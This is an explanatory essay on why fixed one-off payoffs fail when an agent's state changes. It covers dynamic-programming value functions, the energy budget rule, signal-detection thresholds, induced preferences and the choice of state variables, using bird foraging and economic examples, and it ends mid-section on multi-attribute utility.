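# Utility when the agent's state matters: why a one-off payoff fails and how sequential decision models replace it

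## What a utility function is, and what it leaves out when decisions come one after another

A utility function assigns each outcome a number so that, of any two gambles, the agent prefers the one with the higher average number. Economists and philosophers use utility functions to define consistent choice when results are uncertain, and biologists use similar functions to explain why animals feed, hide and breed as they do. The simplest way to apply the idea is to give each option a fixed number based on its immediate payoff and choose the option with the highest number. This works well enough for a single choice. It goes wrong when choices follow one another and each changes the agent's condition, because the same gain can be worth a great deal to an agent that is nearly out of energy, money or time, and almost nothing to one with plenty.

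Biologists' standard example is a small bird in a northern winter. *Adaptive temperature regulation in the little bird in winter* (Brodin, Nilsson and Nord, 2017) describes tits and chickadees that weigh 10 to 13 grams and keep a daytime body temperature of 41 to 43 °C, which may be 70 to 80 degrees above that of their surroundings. These birds cannot forage in the dark, so each day they have to put on almost 10% of their lean body mass in fat, which they burn overnight. But a heavy bird may be too clumsy to escape a sparrowhawk, and a bird looking for food is more exposed than one resting in cover. All afternoon, the bird has to balance the risk of starving overnight against the risk of being caught by a predator, and the right balance depends on how fat it already is and how long it has until dusk.

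### One number per outcome

An outcome is a way things may turn out that matters to the agent for its own sake. For the bird the shortest list has two entries, alive tomorrow morning and dead. Each act open to the bird gives each outcome some probability. An expected value is an average weighted by such probabilities: a bush that yields 4 units of food half the time and nothing the other half has an expected yield of 2. Expected utility is the same kind of average, taken over utilities:

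EU(act) = the sum, over all outcomes, of P(outcome, given the act) × U(outcome)

A utility function has to capture how far apart outcomes are in value, as well as their order. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella. The walker puts the chance of rain at 60%. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but the walker should leave the umbrella, because leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 and taking it has 4.

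Gambles fix the spacing between utilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If we assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1, Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller has no preference between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is 0.75.

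John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 when this procedure can succeed across the board. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* sets it out, the theorem rests on four conditions:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: the comparisons never run in a circle.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
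- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same chance of some third thing does not reverse the preference between them. If full reserves are better for the bird than half-full ones, then full reserves with a 10% chance of a hawk are better than half-full reserves with the same 10%.

An agent's preferences over gambles meet all four consistency conditions if and only if some utility function assigns a number to each outcome such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales.

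Continuity is the condition that people object to, because it implies that a modest gain is worth risking any outcome, even death, if the chance of that outcome is small enough. Many people say they would not accept any chance of death for 10 dollars, yet they will cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of being killed. A bird that leaves cover for a seed also risks death for a small gain.

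A utility function can represent an agent's preferences even if the agent calculates nothing. *Utility and rational decision-making* (Wahde, 2007) applies this idea to *Stentor*, a single-celled animal with no nervous system that escapes noxious substances by turning away, reversing its cilia, contracting, or letting go of its rock. A rule that always picks the behaviour with the highest current utility reproduces its sequence of escapes quite accurately.

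The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes objections to expected utility based on infinite value, goods that cannot readily be compared, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. Sequences of decisions raise a separate problem about what counts as an outcome, and it arises even for an agent to whom none of these objections applies.

Daniel Bernoulli described the problem in 1738. A lottery ticket costs 9,000 ducats and gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. Bernoulli held that a rich man would be sensible to buy it and a pauper would not, although the prizes are the same for both. If the worth of money is the logarithm of the buyer's total wealth, much as Bernoulli proposed, then anyone with more than 49,500 ducats should buy the ticket and anyone with less should refuse. Assigning a fixed number to each level of final wealth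 can give both answers, which no fixed number for "winning 20,000 ducats" can do.

### Three numbers that all go by the name of utility

The bird's afternoon has the same structure, with more steps. Suppose the bird needs 10 units of fat at dusk to last the night, no hawk is nearby, and two bushes are within reach. Each visit to the steady bush adds 2 units. Each visit to the variable bush adds either 4 units or nothing, with equal chances. People use "utility" for three different numbers in this story.

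One measure is the immediate payoff, which is what an act brings in at once. Either bush yields 2 units on average, so the bushes tie by this measure. An agent uses a one-off payoff if it gives each bush a fixed number on this basis, regardless of its own reserves and what it will do next.

The final payoff is the number assigned to the agent's last state. The bird gets 1 if it reaches dusk with at least 10 units, and 0 otherwise.

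Then there is the value of being in a state partway through the day, which is the best average final payoff that the bird can still reach from there in the time left. A value function lists this number for every state and every time. For the two bushes it looks like this:

| Fat reserves | At dusk | One visit left | Two visits left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
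| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the row for 6 units, the bird will die if it is already dusk. With one visit left, the steady bush would bring it only to 8, but the variable bush gives it an even chance of reaching 10 and surviving. With two visits left, it can go to the steady bush twice and be sure of surviving. So 6 units of fat are worth 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on how many visits are left.

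Reserves and time left are both state variables, quantities that affect what the agent can gain or lose from now on. Here "state" means the agent's condition, though decision theorists often use the word for facts outside the agent's control, such as rain in the umbrella example. Brodin and colleagues gave their model bird two state variables that its decisions can change: its fat and how many degrees it has let its body cool to save energy. The bird can respond to the weather but cannot change it. It makes a new decision every five minutes, 288 times a day, through a winter of up to 100 days. At daybreak after the last night, it gets a final payoff of 1 if it has enough fat left to warm itself up and 0 if it does not.

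A bird facing that many decisions needs a policy, a rule that names an action for every state and time. McNamara, Houston and Collins call this a strategy in *Optimality Models in Behavioural Biology*. They explain that whether an animal should expose itself to a predator for a morsel of food depends on how much food it will get later, which depends partly on how it will behave later. So we can't identify the best action now without specifying the animal's future behaviour. For example, a bird with 6 units and two visits left is certain to survive if it goes to the steady bush both times, but has only a three-quarters chance if it goes to the variable bush both times.

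Biology's version of the value function is reproductive value. McNamara and colleagues define it, in the simplest setting, as the number of surviving offspring that an animal can expect to produce from now on, given its present state. A bird does not breed in midwinter, so as an approximation they give every bird with enough fat at dusk the same reproductive value, K, and every other bird 0. Setting K to 1 rescales all the values without changing any choice, so a model of a winter's day can use the chance of survival instead. Fat and the danger from hawks have no natural common unit, but both affect the expected number of future offspring, so the bird's options can be compared on that scale.

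Reproductive value and the economist's utility can coincide, but they differ. Houston and Rosenström (2023) point out in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging* that utility describes whatever an individual prefers, while reproductive value is a fact about its descendants, regardless of its preferences. An explanation based on reproductive value therefore supplies a utility function, but a utility function that fits an animal's choices need not make evolutionary sense.

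### Attitudes to risk

In this literature, "risk" usually means variability of return, not danger from predators. Suppose an animal can choose between one unit of food for certain and a gamble with equal chances of two units or nothing. It is risk-averse if it prefers the certain unit and risk-prone if it prefers the gamble. The two options must have the same average return and offer the same kind of reward. Houston and Rosenström object on this ground to a well-known comparison of dogs and wolves, in which the animals chose between a dry food pellet and a gamble between their favourite food and a stone. The wolves took the gamble, but that may show only how much they like their favourite food.

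The shape of the function that converts reserves into value is enough to make a bird either risk-averse or risk-prone. Suppose the bird can have 8 units of reserves for certain, or take a gamble with even odds of 6 or 10. If its chances of survival at 6, 8 and 10 units are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the curve is concave, meaning each extra unit helps less than the one before. The certain option gives a 0.8 chance of survival and the gamble averages 0.7, so the bird should be risk-averse. This is an example of Jensen's inequality. If the chances are instead 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, the curve is convex, meaning it steepens as it rises. The gamble then averages 0.5 and the certain option gives 0.3, so the bird should be risk-prone.

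A step-shaped utility function can make the same animal avoid risk or seek it, depending on its reserves. With one visit left, a bird with 8 units should go to the steady bush, which takes it exactly to the threshold. A bird with 6 should go to the variable bush, because only that bush can get it there. This is the pattern behind the energy budget rule, by which a forager gambles when it expects to fall short and plays safe otherwise. No one-off payoff for each bush can guide both birds correctly. If the steady bush has the higher payoff, the leaner bird chooses it and starves. If the variable bush does, the fatter bird chooses it and halves its chance of survival. If the payoffs are equal, neither bird has a reason to choose the right bush.

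The sharp step exists only at dusk. Houston and Rosenström stress that earlier in the day, a bird below the threshold still has time to reach it, and value rises with reserves along a smooth S-shaped curve. The column for two visits left shows a rough beginning of that curve. There can also be more than one step. In another of their examples, an animal that gets enough food to survive has a value of 5, and one that also gets enough to breed immediately has a value of 7. A fixed return that just covers survival gives 5. A mildly variable option that yields either survival alone or survival with breeding averages 6, and a wildly variable one that yields either death or breeding averages 3.5. The best choice is the mildly variable option, which neither "risk-averse" nor "risk-prone" describes very well.

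### Consistency, with the chooser held still

If an animal picks one of two bushes at noon and the other at four o'clock, an observer may suspect that it has no stable preferences. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) sets out the conditions that economists use to test whether preferences are stable.

Transitivity means that if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. A well-known argument for it is the money pump, in which a trader leads an agent with circular preferences through a series of trades back to the option it started with, collecting a fee on the way.

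Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the preference between two options to stay the same when a third, inferior option is added. (This differs from von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence, which concerns mixtures of gambles.) Under a strict version for agents whose choices vary, a bird that splits its visits 60 to 40 between two bushes must still visit those two in a ratio of three to two after a third bush appears.

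Regularity is a weaker condition, requiring only that adding an option never makes an existing option more likely to be chosen. The third bush may draw visits away from the first, but it may not raise the first bush's share above 60%.

All three conditions assume that the chooser's state stays constant. Schuck-Paim and colleagues give the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. These preferences form a cycle, but nobody would call the diner irrational, because eating dinner changed the diner's state. Experimenters can often avoid this problem with people by describing the options in words, but animals have to learn about the options by eating from them, which changes their state. In Schuck-Paim and colleagues' experiments with starlings, the strength of the birds' preference between two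 food options changed with how much they had recently eaten, with no third option present.

So an agent's choices may look erratic from outside and still follow a single policy aimed at a single final payoff. The designer or biologist has to decide which quantity can be fixed once and for all: the immediate payoff of an act, the final payoff, or the value of being in a state.

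## How to tell when a one-off payoff gives the wrong answer

A fixed payoff for each act is the simplest model to work with, and it often does no harm. But it can recommend the wrong act if any of three conditions holds. The first is that the best choice changes with the agent's state even though the options stay the same. The second is that a penalty in the payoff really stands for the loss of the agent's future. The third is that the agent has to make another decision before it learns how a gamble turned out.

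### Keep the options and change the state

Suppose a bird has time for one more visit before dusk. It can take one unit of food for certain, or a coin flip that yields two units or none. Both options average one unit. The bird's chance of surviving the night depends on how much food it still needs:

| Food still needed | Survival with the sure unit | Survival with the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
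| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% |

A bird that needs one unit should take the sure food, and a bird that needs two should gamble.

It is tempting to rescue the fixed payoff by bending it. Perhaps two units of food are not worth exactly twice as much as one, and the right curve would produce both choices. It can't. Let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be any numbers at all for getting no food, one unit and two units. The bird that needs one unit makes the right choice only if

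u(1) > ½u(0) + ½u(2)

and the bird that needs two makes the right choice only if

u(1) < ½u(0) + ½u(2).

A number can't be both above and below the same average, so no such utilities exist. The proof holds for a curve of any shape.

A final payoff does work here, as it did with the two bushes. Say it is 1 for a bird with at least 2 units at dusk and 0 for any other. A bird that already has 1 unit then gets 1 from the sure food and an average of 0.5 from the coin flip, while a bird with nothing gets 0 and 0.5. (With several visits left, the calculation has to start from dusk and work backwards, which is the subject of a later section.)

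The states worth comparing are those on either side of a threshold. Someone who compared only a bird that needs nothing with a bird that needs three units would find the two options tied in both cases, and might wrongly conclude that reserves make no difference.

Nor does a low state always call for a gamble. The energy budget rule, as Houston and Rosenström set it out, compares two quantities:

reserves now + (average gain per hour × hours left), and the reserves needed at dusk

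The forager should gamble when the reserves it can expect to end with are less than it needs, and play safe when they are more. Take a bird with 2 units that gains 1 unit an hour and needs 8. With seven hours left, it can expect to reach 9, so it should play safe. With the same 2 units but only five hours left, it can expect to reach 7, so it should gamble.

Houston and Rosenström criticise psychologists who have extended the rule to claim that anyone far from a goal should take risks. They also describe an exception to the rule. An animal that gains food on average can still do better by gambling if it breeds on reaching some upper level of reserves and disease may kill it before it gets there. Varying only the reserves is therefore not enough, because the time left and the background dangers may also change the answer.

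### Ask whether a cost is really the loss of a future

An animal hears a rustle in the leaves, which could be the wind or a predator. *Signal detection models as contextual bandits* uses this example to introduce signal detection theory, the standard account of how to act on ambiguous evidence. The animal can run or keep foraging, and it can make a mistake either by running when there is no predator (a false alarm) or by foraging when there is one (a miss).

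Let p be the chance that a predator is present, before the animal hears anything, and let x be the loudness of the sound. P(x | danger) is how likely that loudness is with a predator nearby, and P(x | safe) is how likely it is without one. Each combination of act and situation has a payoff, V. Running is the better choice when the loss it prevents, weighted by the chance of danger, exceeds the loss it causes, weighted by the chance of safety:

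p × P(x | danger) × [V(run, danger) − V(forage, danger)] > (1 − p) × P(x | safe) × [V(forage, safe) − V(run, safe)]

Rearranging gives the standard rule. Run if

P(x | danger) / P(x | safe) > (1 − p)/p × [V(forage, safe) − V(run, safe)] / [V(run, danger) − V(forage, danger)]

The left side measures how strongly the sound indicates a predator. The right side is the prior odds of safety multiplied by the harm of a false alarm relative to the harm of a miss. Louder sounds indicate a predator more strongly, so the rule amounts to running from any sound above a threshold loudness.

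Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, give payoffs for an animal with middling reserves. Running is worth 0.8555, foraging in safety 0.9043, and foraging beside a predator 0, because the predator kills it. A false alarm loses 0.0488 and a miss loses 0.8555, a ratio of 0.057. If predators are present 10% of the time, the prior odds of safety are 9 to 1, and the animal should run whenever the evidence ratio exceeds 9 × 0.057, or about 0.51. At that threshold, the chance of a predator is only about 5%. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same reasoning to explain why anxiety, pain and vomiting are so often false alarms, since each does little harm compared with the disaster it might prevent.

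The standard rule also appears to settle what an animal should do when predators become more common. Suppose loudness follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 when the animal is safe and on 2 when a predator is near. With the payoffs above, the threshold for running is 1.04 if predators are present 5% of the time, 0.67 at 10% and 0.26 at 20%. The threshold falls as predators become more common, so the animal should run more often. This seems obvious, and Trimmer and colleagues quote researchers on emotion and on bodily defences who take it for granted.

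But the calculation holds all four payoffs fixed while p changes, when at least one of them must change too. The 0.8555 that the animal loses by dying is its chance of living long enough to breed, which depends on how many predators it will meet tomorrow.

Trimmer and colleagues built a model in which the payoffs depend on the animal's future prospects. The animal uses one unit of energy at each step and finds two units whenever it forages. It dies if its reserves reach zero or if it forages with a predator present, and it breeds if it reaches 10 units. For each level of reserves, they calculated the threshold for running from a sound that gave the best chance of breeding. As predators became more common, the thresholds went up, so the animal should ignore some sounds that it would have run from in a safer world.

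The algebra is easier to follow in McNamara and Trimmer (2019), in *Sequential choices using signal detection theory can reverse classical predictions*, who removed starvation from the model. Let θ be the chance that the animal ever raises its reserves by one unit. At the next step it may forage and survive, with probability b, and it is then one unit up. Or it may run, with probability a, and it is then one unit down and has to climb two units, which it manages with probability θ × θ. So

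θ = b + aθ²

and the solution that lies below 1 is

θ = (1 − √(1 − 4ab)) / 2a

The chance of climbing k units is θ^k, so the best threshold is the one that maximizes θ, however far the animal is from breeding.

Now take an animal one unit short of a goal worth 1. If it forages safely, it gets 1. If it runs, it has two units to climb, so its prospects are worth θ². If it forages beside a predator, it gets 0. A miss therefore costs θ² and a false alarm costs 1 − θ². More predators mean a lower θ, even for an animal that uses the best threshold. The future that it loses by dying shrinks, and the cost of running for nothing grows. With the same bell curves as before and no other causes of death, McNamara and Trimmer's equations give these values:

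| Chance of a predator at each step | Prior odds of safety | θ | Future lost by dying (θ²) | Cost of a false alarm (1 − θ²) | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 9 to 1 | 0.976 | 0.952 | 0.048 | 0.61 |
| 20% | 4 to 1 | 0.931 | 0.866 | 0.134 | 0.76 |

From the top row to the bottom, the prior odds of safety fall by a factor of almost five, which alone would lower the threshold for running. But the threshold rises, because the loss from a false alarm relative to a miss grows more than sevenfold. Most of that growth comes from the loss from a false alarm, which increases more than sixfold because an animal that runs for nothing has to win back the lost food among the same predators. The future lost by dying shrinks by only about 12%.

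The reversal has conditions:

- Running has to leave the animal worse off later. If it could run and keep its reserves, the standard prediction would hold.
- The danger has to last. If predators are common now but will probably leave soon, the animal should run and feed afterwards.
- Other causes of death complicate the pattern. If disease may kill the animal at any step, then as predators go from rare to common it should first become more ready to run and later less so. When predators are very rare, most sounds are harmless, and each escape gives disease more time to strike before the animal breeds.

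Trimmer and colleagues found the same reversal when they replaced the goal of reaching a breeding weight with surviving a fixed period, such as a winter, or maximising expected lifespan. It can happen even without reserves, for example when an animal has to make a dangerous journey and can choose when to move. Their work is purely theoretical, but they cite an experiment in which cichlid fish that had lived with high risk responded less to alarm cues than those that had lived with low risk. They acknowledge that the wider evidence is mixed.

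Treating the value of an animal's future as fixed can also mislead researchers who infer what an animal perceives from its behaviour. Trimmer and colleagues argue that a caged animal may startle at every ambiguous noise because it perceives little threat and can safely interrupt its feeding, while an animal that feels constantly in danger has to keep eating. The standard account would instead conclude that the animal that startles must think its surroundings dangerous.

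### Ask whether another decision comes before the result

A farmer has to sow one of two crops before the season's weather is clear. Sowing the first crop (plan a) earns 10 in a wet year (case G) and nothing in a dry year (case B). Sowing the second (plan b) earns the reverse. A farmer who is certain of either case can choose the plan that suits it and earn 10, but if G and B are equally likely, either plan earns 5 on average.

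No fixed utilities for G and B can reproduce this. If each is worth 10, the expected utility of a coin flip between them is also 10. In general, if G has probability q, the farmer's prospects are worth

the larger of 10q and 10(1 − q)

This traces a V, with its lowest point at q = ½. Expected utility would require a straight line.

V violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence condition. If plan a earns 11 in a wet year, the farmer prefers G for certain, worth 11, to B for certain, worth 10. Independence requires the farmer to keep that preference when each option is mixed with an even chance of B. But the first option becomes a coin flip between G and B, worth 5.5, while the second is still B for certain, worth 10, so the farmer now prefers the second.

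Economists call these induced preferences because they result from the agent's best plan for each gamble. The usual references are Kreps and Porteus's *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and induced preferences* (1979) and Machina's *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences* (1984). *The Cost of Delayed Lottery Resolution* (1988) applies the point to anyone who must decide how much to spend while waiting for a lottery result. For that person, the lottery's utility will not equal its expected utility.

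The farmer is rational and maximises average earnings throughout, but may seem irrational to an observer who sees the gambles and not the sowing. Milne and Kelsey, in *Induced Preferences and Decision-Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, consider a decision-maker who obeys the standard axioms but can take hidden actions that affect the probabilities of outcomes. To an outsider, this person's probabilities may not seem to add up properly.

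A hidden decision can matter even when the agent's favourite outcome never changes. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, describe a student who prefers school b to school a wherever she lives, but would like to live near whichever school she attends. Suppose the four combinations have these values:

| | House near a | House near b |
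|---|---|---|
| Place at school a | 5 | 1 |
| Place at school b | 7 | 10 |

If she has an even chance of each school and has to buy a house before she learns which one she got, the house near a is worth 6 on average and the house near b is worth 5.5, so she buys near a. If she learns her school first, she can average 7.5. Hearing early is worth 1.5 to her, although it doesn't change which school she gets or which she prefers.

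People may also want to know early for its own sake. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, model a person who can distinguish between lotteries by when their uncertainty resolves. Ergin and Sarver give the example of an employee who may get a promotion in a few years. Hearing now helps her plan her spending if she can save or borrow, but the Kreps and Porteus model allows her to prefer hearing now even if she can do neither. Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026), in *Time Consistency Temporal Resolution and Separation*, call this second preference "psychic" and distinguish it from wanting to learn about one's income early in order to plan.

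It is hard to tell from choices alone whether a person likes early news for its own sake or wants it in order to act on it. Ergin and Sarver proved that, under their axioms, any preference for early news can be represented as if the person took some unseen action before the outcome, such as buying furniture or preparing mentally. So a modeller who finds an unexplained taste for early news has good reason to look for a missing decision before adding the taste to the utility function.

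Some people prefer to wait, and Faria (2016), in *Time, Hope, and Independence*, argues that hope can be a reason to do so. She represents this preference with the Kreps and Porteus model and argues that it need not make people inconsistent over time. In her account, they can still choose tomorrow what they would choose today for tomorrow, but they give up the rule that a series of chances is equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds.

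The farmer's case is simpler to fix. The model has to include the sowing decision and what the farmer knows when making it. Ordinary expected utility then applies to the final earnings.

### When a fixed payoff is good enough

A fixed payoff is safe to use when the stakes are small and value changes smoothly with the agent's state. In Bernoulli's lottery, the 9,000-ducat ticket brings an average gain of 1,000 ducats, but to a buyer with 50,000 ducats and logarithmic utility it is only as good as a sure gain of about 10. The difference of about 990 is the risk premium, the amount by which variability lowers the gamble's value. If the price and the prize are both a hundred times smaller, the average gain falls a hundredfold to 10 ducats, but the risk premium falls about ten thousandfold to about 0.1, so the buyer can safely go by the average.

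A one-off payoff works only when the stakes are small compared with the distance to any threshold. One unit of food is a large stake for a bird that needs exactly one to survive. The stakes must also stay small when added up over repeated decisions. One unnecessary escape may use very little of an animal's energy, but a rule that makes it run at every rustle can use up all its reserves.

A one-off payoff also works better when reserves are ample, for a similar reason. For a buyer with a million ducats, the risk premium takes only about 50 ducats off the full-sized ticket's average gain of 1,000. A bird with enough fat for the night survives whichever of the two food options it takes, so a fixed ranking of them cannot harm it that night. Houston and Rosenström note that models where the animal only has to avoid starving can also leave out a chance of death that is the same for every option,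 because it does not change the best policy. It does matter if the animal is also trying to reach a breeding weight.

A one-off payoff is also sound when the choice affects no later decision and its payoffs are fixed. McNamara and Trimmer accept the standard theory of false alarms under those conditions. Trimmer and colleagues suggest that single-decision models can also suit a choice that sets the course of a life, such as whether a young male salmon becomes a "jack", which breeds early and small, or a "hooknose", which breeds later and large. The modeller can give each path a lifetime payoff and compare them once. Choosing where to lay eggs can require a sequential model even if the animal lays only once, because it may inspect and reject many sites first, and whether it should reject one depends on what it can expect to find next.

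## How to choose the state variables and the final payoff

Before solving a sequential model, the modeller has to list the state variables and give a final payoff to each state in which the agent may end. A mistake in either will distort the resulting choices, however well the modeller solves the model.

### Two histories that end in the same state

In *State variables*, Powell prefers a definition from books on control engineering, in which the state is all the information a modeller needs now to model the system from now on. Powell recalls that a renowned probability theorist answered "that which cannot be defined" when Powell asked what a state variable is.

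We can test a choice of state variables by comparing histories that leave the agent in the same state at the same time. If the agent's prospects differ between two such histories when the same actions follow, the state is missing a variable. If this never happens, whatever actions follow, the state has the Markov property, which means that once we know the present state, knowing the past doesn't help us predict the future.

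*Introduction*, a chapter of Mahajan's lecture notes, splits the test into two parts. For every action, the state must predict both the immediate payoff and the next state as well as the full history would. Mahajan proves that an agent that looks only at a state passing both parts can do as well as one that remembers everything. In slides on the same subject, Mahajan traces the idea to a 1958 paper by Nerode, in which two histories count as the same if every sequence of future inputs leads to the same outputs.

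The bird needs 10 units of fat at dusk to survive. With 6 units and one visit left, its best chance of survival is 0.5. But if it hid seeds that morning and can recover 4 units' worth in a single visit, it is sure to survive. Its fat and time left are the same in both cases, so those two variables aren't enough to determine its chance of survival. The model has to track stored food as well.

Lucas, Pravosudov and Zielinski (2001), in *A reevaluation of the logic of pilferage effects*, built a model of this kind for small songbirds such as chickadees. Every 20 minutes, the bird can search for food to eat, search for food to hide, retrieve hidden food, or rest. Its two state variables, apart from time, are its body mass and the number of items in its cache.

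The model needs separate variables for body weight and cache size because birds with the same total stored energy can have different prospects. For example, a bird that weighs 11 grams and has no cache has the same stored energy as one that weighs 9 grams and has 50 hidden items, each worth 0.04 grams of fat. By the model's formula, a predator that finds the heavier bird has about a 10% chance of killing it, compared with 8% for the lighter bird. But the lighter bird would need more than two hours to retrieve its whole cache, and other animals may steal from it first.

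Leaving out the cache would also have led to a wrong conclusion about predators. In Lucas and colleagues' simulations, a hundredfold change in the chance of meeting a predator had little effect on body mass as long as the birds kept caches. The effect was noticeable only when theft was so heavy that the birds stopped hiding food, which is the only situation that a model with fat alone describes.

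State variables can also lie outside the agent's body. In one version of the model, each day has a 90% chance of being good for finding food, whatever the day before was like. The modeller can then ignore yesterday's weather but has to include today's, because it lasts until dusk. In another version, food patches change during the day. A bird in a poor patch has a 60% chance of being in a good one 20 minutes later, and a bird in a good patch has an 80% chance, so the state has to include the quality of the current patch.

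The state sometimes needs to include past values of a variable. In one of Powell's examples, tomorrow's price depends on today's price and those of the two days before, so the state consists of all three prices. A variable can be left out only if it affects neither the payoffs nor how the other variables change. Plumage colour, for instance, may matter in a model of finding a mate but not in one of surviving January.

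That example suggests that the right list of state variables depends on the agent's goal. Powell discusses an example from a textbook by Puterman, in which a traveller has to cross a network of roads with different costs. If the traveller wants to minimise the total cost, the state only needs to include their present location. If they want to minimise the second-highest cost on the route, it must also include the two highest costs so far. A modeller who changes the goal therefore has to run the test again.

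### When part of the environment is hidden

A bird may not know at dawn whether the day is good or bad. A policy can use only what the bird knows, so the state can't include the true type of day. Modellers usually include a belief instead, which assigns a probability to each possibility.

Suppose that a visit to a bush turns up food 60% of the time on good days and 30% of the time on bad ones, and that the bird starts with a 90% belief in a good day. After one empty visit, Bayes' rule gives

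(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 0.84

and after two empty visits the belief falls to 0.75. After one success and one failure it is 0.91, in whichever order they came. The two orders are different histories, but they leave the bird with the same belief and the same food, so its prospects are the same. Mahajan proves in general that the belief passes both parts of the test, and that the agent can update it from its last action and latest observation without going back over the rest of its history.

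A best guess can't replace the probabilities. A bird that is 55% sure of a good day and one that is 95% sure would both guess "good", but they may need quite different reserves in case they are wrong. Sometimes a shorter summary is enough. For a machine whose wear can't be seen between inspections, the state can be its condition after the last inspection and the time since then.

### What each extra variable costs

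Each extra variable adds a lot of computation because it multiplies the number of combinations by its number of levels. Lucas and colleagues divided body mass, which ran from 8 to 12 grams, into 100 steps and allowed up to 300 items in the cache, which gives about 30,000 combinations. A seven-hour day has 21 intervals of 20 minutes, so there are 630,000 combinations of state and time per day, and about 41 million over 65 days. Adding good and bad days doubles this to 82 million. Adding a belief about the day instead, in steps of ten percentage points, would multiply the 41 million by 11, to about 450 million.

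To check whether their grid was fine enough, the modellers tried 150 steps of body mass, a maximum cache of 400 items and intervals of 10 minutes. None of these changes affected the results. Making all three at once would have quadrupled the number of combinations without changing the answer.

The choice of whether to include a variable at all deserves the same scrutiny. *Dynamic Optimization and Adaptive Management*, a textbook chapter on human ecology, sketches a model of when a woman should have another child. It has seven state variables: the number of children at each age from 0 to 4, the number of older children, and the mother's energy reserves. Tracking every child's age up to 15 may not be worth the computing time, since children over five have a roughly constant death rate. Even with at most one birth a year, tracking fifteen separate ages instead of five raises the number of possible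 combinations from 2⁵ = 32 to 2¹⁵ = 32,768.

### A common currency for hunger, danger and mating

The state may include grams of fat, hidden seeds, hours of daylight and the chance of a hawk. McNamara and Houston argued in 1986 that reproductive value can serve as a common currency for comparing changes in all of them.

McNamara and colleagues illustrate this with a vole that can stay under cover or come out for a piece of food. Let x be its energy reserves, e the energy in the food, and z the chance that a predator kills it if it comes out. Living through the next period uses one unit of energy. If V gives the vole's reproductive value at the end of that period, staying is worth V(x − 1) and coming out is worth (1 − z) × V(x + e − 1). The vole should come out if

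V(x + e − 1) − V(x − 1) > z × V(x + e − 1)

The left side is the food's value, measured in future offspring. The right side is the chance of death multiplied by the number of future offspring lost if the agent dies.

Suppose the food holds 2 units and the chance of death is 10%. A lean vole can expect 1 future offspring if it stays and 2 if it gets the food, so the food is worth 1 and the danger costs 0.2. It should come out. A fat vole can expect 2.8 offspring if it stays and 3 if it feeds, so the food is worth 0.2 and the danger costs 0.3. It should stay. The food and the predator are the same for both, but there is no fixed exchange rate between them. (The numbers for V are given here; finding them requires solving the model from the end backwards.)

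Mating opportunities can be measured on the same scale. If a father's help raises the number of surviving chicks from 2 to 3, staying gains him 1 chick. If leaving would give him a 60% chance of raising 2 more chicks elsewhere, it gains him 1.2 on average, so he should leave, other things being equal. That chance depends on how many unmated females there are, which depends on what other parents do, so biologists often treat parental care as a game.

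Counting surviving offspring is a simplification. McNamara and colleagues note that offspring may differ in condition, and that those born earlier may leave more descendants because they can start breeding sooner.

A larger simplification is to count only the animal's own survival. Houston and Rosenström discuss a study in which Mayack and Naug measured how the number of honeybees still alive after 6 or 24 hours of starvation depended on how much the bees had eaten beforehand. Mayack and Naug called the resulting curve an "empirical utility function". Kacelnik and El Mouden objected that reproductive value depends on more than survival, and for social insects the growth of the colony matters too.

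Houston and Rosenström add that, even if avoiding starvation were all that mattered, the time an animal can survive without food would not measure its reproductive value. Reserves that last 10 hours add a great deal to that value if food returns after 8 hours, but almost nothing if it returns after 12.

This is a good objection, but a winter model such as Lucas and colleagues' can still use survival as the final payoff if all survivors have about the same prospects in spring. If thin survivors raise fewer young, the final payoff has to be lower for them.

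### How to combine several factors in one function

People and companies usually have no equivalent of reproductive value to settle their trade-offs. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (Keeney and Raiffa, 1993) is the standard work on building a utility function for them from several factors.

Take two factors, food and safety, and scale each from 0 at its worst to 1 at its best. Let F be the score for food and S the score for safety. The simplest combination is a weighted sum:

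U = aF + bS, where a + b = 1

A more flexible form adds an interaction term:

U = aF + bS + (1 − a − b)FS

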